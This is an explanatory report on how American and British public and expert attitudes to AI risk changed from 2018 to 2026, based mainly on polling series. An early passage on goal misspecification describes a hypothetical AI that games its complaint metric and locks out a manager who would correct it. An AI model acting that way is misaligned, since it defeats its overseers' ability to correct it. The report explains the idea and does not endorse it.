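# How public and expert attitudes to AI safety have changed since 2020, and what this means for the field

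## What did the public and AI researchers think about AI risk before ChatGPT?

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Ten years ago the term was narrower and usually meant preventing catastrophe from very capable systems that nobody had yet built. The field was small, and few people outside it had heard of it. By late 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, and candidates for office were campaigning on the issue. The usual baseline for that change is the period before November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Most of the good survey evidence, then and since, comes from the United States.

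### The idea of AI risk

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because people have to state a goal in a form a machine can work with, and the stated goal is often only a stand-in for the real one. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) call the resulting failure "goal misspecification" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to reduce customer complaints and scores it on the number that arrive each week. The system finds that burying the complaints form deep in the website works better than fixing the product. This is only a nuisance, but a more capable system with access to the company's computers might also work out that a manager who noticed would put the form back, which would raise the number of complaints, and that locking the manager out of the website would prevent this. It could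 then lock the manager out even though nobody had asked it to and it had no ill will.

Early safety researchers worried that someone would build a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and give it a slightly wrong goal. They thought this could lead to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. They feared that loss of control could in turn pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future.

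### What the American public thought in 2018

In January 2019, the Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford, published one of the fullest surveys of the period, by the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Respondents read a short definition of AI with five examples of its use, then said whether they supported developing it. About 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% did not know. The examples came from a mostly benign list (spam filters, translation, diagnosis of skin cancer), which may have raised support slightly.

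Zhang and Dafoe also asked about global risks, which they defined as events that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each person considered five risks out of fifteen, estimated the chance of each one happening within ten years, and rated its impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). AI came close to the bottom on both counts, as these averages from the Center for the Governance of AI show:

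| Risk | Average estimated likelihood | Average impact (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

People probably did not mean the 45% chance of global harm within a decade literally. Taken at face value, their answers imply that about eight of the fifteen disasters would strike within ten years, and Zhang and Dafoe suspected that respondents had clustered around the middle option on the scale, 40–60%. The order of the risks is therefore more informative than the percentages.

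AI may have ranked so low because the average American did not see it as much of a threat. Zhang and Dafoe suggested another explanation, that people worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to be more than ten years away. Some of their other results fit this. Only 31% of respondents supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and 27% were opposed. About 26% expected its long-run effect on humanity to be good and 34% expected it to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would arrive by 2028. AI researchers in an earlier survey had expected them much later.

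It is also possible that many people formed their views as they answered. When Zhang and Dafoe asked which products used AI, only 36% picked Google Search and 28% picked film or book recommendations. A 2017 poll they cite found nearly half of Americans unfamiliar with AI, and in the European Union fewer than half of residents had heard, read or seen anything about it in the previous year. People who know little about a subject can easily give inconsistent answers, such as ranking AI below floods and cyber attacks in one question and calling it a possible cause of extinction in another.

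Americans were more concerned about problems closer to daily life. Of thirteen AI problems that governments and companies might have to manage, respondents ranked surveillance, data privacy, fake online content and AI-assisted cyber attacks highest. A failure of a critical AI system that kills a tenth of humanity or more ranked lowest on likelihood and importance combined. But the importance ratings differed little, ranging from 2.47 to 2.62 on a scale with a maximum of 3, so Americans seem to have thought that all thirteen problems deserved attention. Most respondents (82%) also agreed that AI and robots need careful management, compared with 88% in a 2017 European Union survey.

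Support for AI development was higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%), and higher among men (47%) than women (35%). The survey also found more support for building high-level machine intelligence among men (39%) than women (25%), which suggests that fear of superintelligence was not mainly a male concern, as some commentators had claimed. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of surveys from many countries, found higher trust in AI in East Asia.

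### Why most AI researchers set the subject aside

The best-known objection was that the danger was too far off. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Fortune, 2016). He had explained in an earlier interview, quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that".

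That remark is about method as much as dates, because engineers improve a thing by building it and watching it fail, and in 2015 there was no superintelligence to watch. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that AI was still very limited and that almost all the value of deep learning, the dominant technique, came from supervised learning. In supervised learning, a program studies examples that people have already labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and learns to label new ones. Such a program does not make plans that people could lose control of. Arguments about systems that would make plans and resist interference with them had to rest on thought experiments, which looked like speculation to many working researchers.

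Official assessments were much the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), a study for Stanford University by a panel of mostly AI researchers, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. A month later, the Obama administration concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" and that machines with general, human-like intelligence were decades away, according to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016).

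Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, concluded from a 2016 survey that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5% said ten to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years and 25% said never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

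In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They argued that a danger can be distant and still serious, and that by Etzioni's reasoning governments should also ignore climate change. They recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about timing, but not how often experts are wrong, and plenty of technologies that people once thought were close have never arrived.

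Their stronger argument in reply was that making advanced AI safe might take decades of research, in which case a 25-year horizon is a reason to start now. Ng could answer that research begun too early would focus on the wrong kind of machine. Much of the disagreement was about how much useful work was possible before the systems existed, and neither side could show this.

Many researchers outside AI safety did not dismiss the risk in private. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, and nearly half wanted more safety research.

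### Why safety advocates addressed insiders

People who took the risk seriously focused mostly on AI researchers, donors and officials. In 2015 dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research into the effects of AI on society. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose backers included Elon Musk, gave out $6.5 million in research grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small Californian nonprofit that was working on the problem before the subject was widely respected. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) records that safety groups also sent comments to the White House while it was preparing its 2016 report.

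Part of the explanation is that advocates were asking for research and coordination, which a few hundred computer scientists and their funders could do much more to provide in 2014 than ordinary voters could. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates said they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted work to begin anyway because a good outcome would probably take several decades of effort.

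The 2015 blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes how critics changed their objection once some academics and businesspeople had voiced concern. They replied that no real expert in the field shared it, and magazines ran articles contrasting Musk or Bill Gates with the engineers who supposedly knew better. While critics could say this, winning over one respected AI researcher was probably worth more than winning over thousands of members of the public.

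Publicity also tended to distort the message. The World Economic Forum piece had to explain that no serious person expected an AI to "wake up" and want to kill people, and that the fear was that human extinction would be a side effect of something else. Dafoe and Russell made the same complaint about the press two years later, and Etzioni agreed with them on this point. Zhang found that the public, unlike AI researchers, tended to think about AI as if it were a person, and a mass campaign would have run into this habit.

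Because of this approach, the safety community had no public constituency when it spoke to governments, which could set its concerns aside as long-term problems. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that housed the 2018 survey team, acknowledged that technology companies and governments dominated the policy discussion. Zhang and Dafoe expected the public to become more influential over time, as it had on immigration and climate change, and they saw AI's low ranking among global risks as an opportunity to educate the public.

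### How to read the surveys

A poll of 2,000 people can describe 260 million adults only if the sample is representative, meaning that it resembles the population. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for the 2018 survey, selected 2,000 who matched the population on gender, age, race and education, and then weighted their answers. If a group makes up 20% of the country but only 10% of the sample, each member's answers count double. Weighting corrects for traits that the pollster measures but may miss others, such as an unusual interest in technology. Surveys of experts are more exposed to this problem, known as selection bias. Etzioni heard from 80 of 193 fellows, so the views of the other 113 are unknown.

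Even perfectly random samples differ by chance. The margin of error measures this variation, usually as the range that would capture the true figure in 95 out of 100 such samples. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which a share *p* gives some answer, it is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 41% of 2,000 people support a proposal, the margin is about 2 percentage points either way, and weighting makes it somewhat larger. A comparison of two polls is subject to the uncertainty in both. If two polls of 1,000 people each find support near 50%, a difference of less than about 4 points could be due to chance alone.

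Question wording can affect poll results more than chance does, and the margin of error does not account for it. In a 2017 poll by the firm Morning Consult, 51% of Americans supported continuing AI research and 31% were opposed. The following year's figures were 41% and 22%, probably because the 2018 question let people say "neither", which 28% did, and not because support and opposition both fell. A change in answers caused by the wording or order of questions, with no change in opinion, is called a framing effect. The best protection is a trend question, which pollsters put in the same words to new samples over several years.

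A few extreme answers can pull the mean estimate of AI risk far from the median, which is the middle answer. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a 2023 survey, Americans gave a mean estimate of 26% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the median was 15%. An earlier survey by the same team offered verbal options instead of asking for a number, and about 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

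## How much has public concern risen, and when?

In the longest good series of American polls, concern about AI made one large jump, between December 2022 and August 2023, and overall concern has stayed almost level since. Over the same years, young adults have become much more concerned, and people in their fifties and early sixties have become less concerned. Two other series, both starting in 2023, suggest that worry eased for a year or two and then came back. All three series repeat the same questions over time, so changes in wording can explain little of the movement.

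### Concern and excitement

The Pew Research Center, a think tank in Washington, has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. People can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results:

| Field dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
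|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern was about the same in 2021 and 2022, rose by 14 points in less than eight months, and has moved by no more than 2 points since. The rise from 37% in the first survey to 52% in the last could easily be mistaken for a steady climb. The December 2022 survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so its 38% is close to a pre-ChatGPT figure.

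Chance cannot explain the jump. Pew surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022, according to the news site Science & Enterprise, and 11,201 the following summer, according to Pew Research Center (2023). Random variation between samples that large would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 points. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. The 2026 sample was smaller (3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 points), so the small changes since 2023 could easily be noise.

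The 2021 question had a longer introduction, which described AI programs as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do. This probably made little difference, since the 2021 and 2022 results are very close, although a wording effect and a real change could have cancelled each other out. The evidence for the jump does not depend on the 2021 survey.

Most of the increase in concern was matched by a fall in the share of people with mixed feelings. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. The mainly excited were already a small minority before the jump, so their share had little room to fall further afterwards.

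### Younger and older adults

The flat total since 2023 hides two large changes in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, broke down Pew's "more concerned than excited" figures by age:

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
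| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2023, concern jumped by 13 to 16 points in every age group. It then rose another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population, so their rise added roughly 2.6 points to the national figure. Those aged 50 to 64 make up about a quarter, so their fall subtracted roughly 3 points. The other two age groups changed little, and the national figure ended where it had been after the 2023 jump.

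As a result, concern no longer increases with age. In 2023, adults under 30 were 17 percentage points less likely than those aged 50 to 64 to be mainly concerned, but by 2026 they were 8 points more likely.

Many people must have changed their minds between 2023 and 2026, because the new members of each age group can't plausibly account for the changes. People aged 18 to 20 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey, and they make up about a quarter of the youngest group. If the rest of that group had stayed at 42% mainly concerned, about 94% of the newcomers would have to be mainly concerned to bring the figure to 55%. By similar arithmetic, almost none of the newcomers to the 50 to 64 group could be mainly concerned, which is even less plausible.

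Each age group is a much smaller sample than the whole survey, so a change in a single year is weak evidence of a real shift. In a group of 500 people, the margin of error is more than 4 points either way. The fall among those aged 50 to 64 is more convincing because it continued through three surveys in a row, from 59% to 56%, 52% and 47%. The dip and recovery among the over-65s may be due to chance.

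Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were mainly excited barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so those who stopped being mainly concerned seem to have moved to mixed feelings. McClain and Park do not explain why concern fell in this group. Among adults under 30, the mainly excited share dropped from 25% in 2021 to 17% in 2023 and 11% in 2026.

### Fear that AI will end the human race

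Pew asks about AI in daily life, which covers everything from job losses to irritating chatbots. YouGov has repeatedly asked about something much narrower, how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". These are the shares of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned:

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
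| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by 10 points in the twenty months after April 2023, then rose almost all the way back. The first survey had 20,810 respondents, according to YouGov, while the later ones mostly had between 1,000 and 2,000. The low point of 36%, reported by the trade site MarketingProfs, came from a survey of 1,110 people. Two weighted polls of that size could differ by 5 or 6 points by chance alone, and the overall fall and recovery are both larger than that. The rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025, which YouGov (2025) reported as an increase, is only just outside what chance could produce.

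According to YouGov (2026), the share of people who were very concerned was 19% in April 2023 and 18% in April 2026. It barely changed despite major progress in AI over that period.

Overall public concern probably rose again over the summer of 2026. In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%. Liberals are about a quarter of American adults, so their increase alone would raise the overall figure by nearly 5 points from 2023.

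Earlier questions in YouGov's first survey could have affected answers about extinction. Respondents had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about pausing AI development, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, YouGov ran a second survey that dropped the question about human intelligence and asked about a pause only after asking about extinction. It also let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10% did, and asked about eight other threats alongside AI. The result was again 46%, so question order is unlikely to have inflated the first figure, although both surveys took place when warnings about AI were in the news.

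The second survey also shows that the level of concern depends on what pollsters ask about. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Four months later, Pew found that young adults were the age group least likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. These results can both be true, because young people were more worried than older people about human extinction in general (62% against 29%), and many still found AI exciting. Older people could dislike the spread of AI without expecting it to kill everyone.

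Answers to YouGov's broader question about AI's effect on society shifted at about the same time as answers to the one about extinction. The share of Americans who expected a negative effect rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% that June, and it was 46% in April 2026. Most of this rise took place in the first half of 2025, when Pew's total was not rising.

### Harm and good

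The third series comes from the polling company Gallup and Bentley University, which ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who chose "more harm than good" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In 2026, 52% said AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% said it did more good.

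Trust in companies followed a similar pattern. The share of people who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

Among adults under 30, the reversal began a year earlier. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's figures for the same age group also reached a low in 2024, at 39%, then rose to 47% and 55%. The growing concern of young adults is one of the best-supported findings about the period, because two organisations found nearly the same movement using different questions and separate samples.

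Gallup's numbers also imply that adults aged 30 and over have become less negative about AI since 2023. The share of all adults who saw more harm than good hardly changed, while the share among adults under 30 rose by 17 points. If under-30s are a fifth of the adult population, the share among everyone else must have fallen from about 42% to 37%. Pew's age figures also suggest a fall among older adults, though mostly among people aged 50 to 64.

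### Jobs

Expectations about employment have worsened more recently and more uniformly. Pew found that the share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup, which asked about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Among young adults, the share rose by 12 points in Pew's surveys, the largest increase of any age group, and by 13 points in Gallup's.

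Employed Americans' worry about their own jobs has barely changed. The share who told YouGov they were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. It was 36% in April 2026, after YouGov added salary cuts to the question. People seem to expect that most of the losses will affect others.

Pew's main question also measures more than expectations about job losses. Between 2024 and 2026, adults aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to predict job losses (from 69% to 72%) while their overall concern about AI fell by 9 points.

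### Why the series disagree about timing

Much of the disagreement comes from when each series begins. Pew has two surveys from before 2023. YouGov first asked about extinction in April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in AI development. Some of the jump in Pew's results had probably happened by then, and a series that starts near a peak is likely to fall next. Gallup's readings also begin in 2023, so neither YouGov's data nor Gallup's can confirm or contradict the jump, and the evidence for it comes mainly from Pew's question.

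Pew's surveys could also have missed a drop in worry that lasted a few months over the winter. Pew asked its question in August 2024 and again in June 2025. YouGov's lowest readings came between those dates, in December 2024 and March 2025, and its figure had recovered to 43% by the end of June.

The two questions also detect different changes in opinion. Pew asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times. Gallup asks about AI's effects, so someone who finds a chatbot useful may decide that AI does as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about its spread. This could be why Gallup's figure improved by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 while Pew's stayed within 2, but nobody has tested this by asking the same people both questions over time.

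Sampling may account for some of the rest. YouGov draws its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys. If these people follow technology more closely than the general public, their opinions could change faster when AI is in the news. Pew's random recruitment reduces this risk, though Pew also changed its method slightly after June 2024 by adding some telephone interviews to a panel that had been entirely online.

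Several pollsters have found American opinion of AI getting worse since early 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing share of Americans saw AI doing more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. Pew's total is the exception, as its rise from 50% to 52% is too small to count for or against the trend. Pew's figure may also be out of date, because its latest survey ended on 28 June 2026 and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a further increase in concern by late September.

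### Britain and other countries

British trend data are less exact and mostly cover short periods. In 2023 YouGov asked Britons what came to mind first when they thought about AI. Only 18% said the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% said effects on everyday life, such as jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* notes that these figures were essentially the same as earlier that year, even though the government was hosting an international AI safety summit the week of the survey and the press was full of warnings.

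A year later, British attitudes to AI were still fairly favourable. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that people were more likely than not to expect AI to improve their own lives and the economy, although two-thirds thought it would probably increase unemployment. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation commissioned the survey with the research company Public First, which polled more than 2,000 British adults in a repeat of a 2023 survey.

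By 2026, the reports showed more concern. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* describes British adults as increasingly likely to believe that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. It also found 54% worried about employment, up 13 points in a year, but that figure covers employment in general, and the weak labour market may explain much of it. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern, and Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology as a whole. Together, these reports suggest that British opinion soured later than American opinion. The delay is uncertain because no British source here used Pew's question in both 2022 and 2023.

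Comparisons of the *level* of concern between countries are even less reliable. When YouGov asked 1,287 British adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 75% said yes, while 45% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. The British question was about a possible threat at any time and the American one was about extinction, so the gap is very weak evidence of which country is more worried.

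There is less evidence from outside the United States. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys are snapshots. Most countries have no yearly series like Pew's, so it is unclear whether the 2023 jump in concern was mainly American or happened in much of the world. Zhang's finding of higher trust in AI in East Asia reflects opinion before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether people there have since become more worried.

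## How strong is the concern that polls record?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Far fewer think AI is likely to cause extinction, and in early summer only about one voter in seventeen put AI among their two most important issues. Concern is widespread, but the largest headline figures overstate how many people expect a catastrophe and how much concern about AI affects their votes.

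### The Quinnipiac poll

Quinnipiac University published the poll on 30 September, after warnings about "rogue AI agents", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and act against people's wishes. When asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of respondents said very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

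The poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Misuse by humans led by 52% to 33%, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Early safety researchers mainly feared loss of control, so the 73% doesn't measure how many Americans have come to share their view. But people had to choose one answer, and some of the 52% may fear both.

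Respondents had little trust in the leaders of AI companies: 45% had none at all, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. This may help to explain why 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, while 9% were opposed.

Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Of those polled, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

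### Concern and likelihood

Polls about extinction often ask how concerned people are "about the possibility" of it. The answer depends on both how likely a person thinks extinction is and how bad they think it would be. A parent may be far more concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance that a child is seriously ill than about a cold that the child will almost certainly catch. Similarly, someone who gives human extinction a 1% chance and someone who gives it a 50% chance can both truthfully say they are "very concerned". Some people may even think the question asks how terrible extinction would be, and few of them would say that it doesn't concern them.

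Questions about likelihood avoid some of this. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Two months earlier, 45% of adults had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, but the gap suggests that many people are concerned about extinction without expecting it.

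A Politico poll falls between the two kinds of question. The research company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Public First asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% said "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. The reported "about two-thirds" who saw at least a moderate risk combines all three groups. But a moderate risk has no fixed size, and a person might well call a 2% chance of extinction "significant" because so much is at stake.

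These are the results side by side:

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (registered voters) | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | "Almost certain" or "significant" risk that AI could destroy humanity | 37% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
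| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

A real increase in worry may explain some of the difference between the spring and September figures, but the wording of the questions must explain much of it. YouGov's September figure was only 61% even among liberals, so unless moderates were far more worried, the total for its question would also have been well below 73% that month. People can more easily agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of the human race.

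For the same reason, Quinnipiac's 2023 poll is not a baseline for its 73%. It found that 54% of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The question made people choose between the two, so a hopeful person with some worries could answer "help" in 2023 and "somewhat concerned" in 2026 without having changed their mind.

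### What people fear most

When pollsters offer a list of possible harms, people worry most about familiar ones. In a March 2026 YouGov poll about the effects of technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has more detail on AI itself. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked what impact AI would have over the next ten years in thirteen areas, seven of them in February and March and six in June and July. These are some of the results:

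| Area | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 12% | 51% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |

The results of lists like this depend on which concerns the pollster includes, and this one left out extinction and loss of control. A smaller study included something close to loss of control, handing over more and more control to AI systems, which came seventh of sixteen concerns. Travis M. describes the study in *What's scaring people about AI?*. In October 2025, 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform rated each concern after reading a description of it. AI misinformation came first, then scams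 and manipulation, authoritarian control and job losses. Most of the concerns below the top three had such similar scores that their order means little.

Open questions show what people think of when they aren't given a list to choose from. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Answers about jobs were among the most personal in the survey, and people talked about their own work and households. One woman in New Jersey described "AI taking over paying jobs as is, never mind years from now". The largest group of respondents, 33%, had mixed feelings about AI that leaned towards concern.

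Jobs also come up in interviews about AI's speed and control. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a truck driver in rural Minnesota said his main concern was job losses, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said he didn't know where AI was going to land.

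Fear of job losses has grown quickly. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Workers' fears for their own jobs were much steadier until spring 2026, but they may now be rising too. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a September Gallup finding that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year.

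On average, people still worry more for society than for themselves. Travis M.'s study found 55% highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Most participants (54%) were equally worried about both, while 43% were more worried for society and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found a smaller gap in a March survey of 6,594 people. In that survey, 79% were concerned about young people finding fewer jobs because of AI, and 72% about AI driving down wages for "people like you".

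### Slowing down or stopping

Every major poll on the subject in September and October 2026 found more people in favour of slower AI development than against it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC's panel is a random sample of the population, unlike Public First's online survey, so its result deserves somewhat more weight.

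People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac found a similar preference, with "slow down" beating "stop" by 17 points.

The Politico poll seems to show more support for stopping, with 48% saying AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, and 31% wanting it to continue because of the benefits. But people who would have chosen "slow down" in Quinnipiac's poll had to pick a side, and many of them probably picked the pause. Support also depends on how a pollster describes the alternative, since few people will say they are against being careful. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025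 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

Advocacy groups have reported even stronger support for a halt. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. These figures total well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both policies, although a pause would halt the work that slow development allows to continue. The answers are good evidence that respondents want more caution, but much weaker evidence of which policy they prefer.

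In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, asked voters to choose between policies. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they were offered. A sponsor with a cause has some freedom to choose alternatives that make its preferred policy look good, but Quinnipiac, which has no such stake, found 86% support for independent standards. Standards are easy to support, though, because most respondents would not expect to pay for them. When The Argument asked about banning automation in particular industries, voters opposed most of the bans. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most impact.

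Many Americans also want AI's benefits. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong no matter what its benefits were. A person who hopes for new medicines but fears for their job has good reason to prefer slowing AI development to either stopping it or letting it continue at full speed.

### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The Argument's poll is the clearest evidence that AI had low salience in early summer 2026. Only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their top two issues, although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI in their top two.

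These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and gave AI priority. Another 4% or so gave AI priority without thinking extinction likely, so most voters who prioritized AI must have had other reasons.

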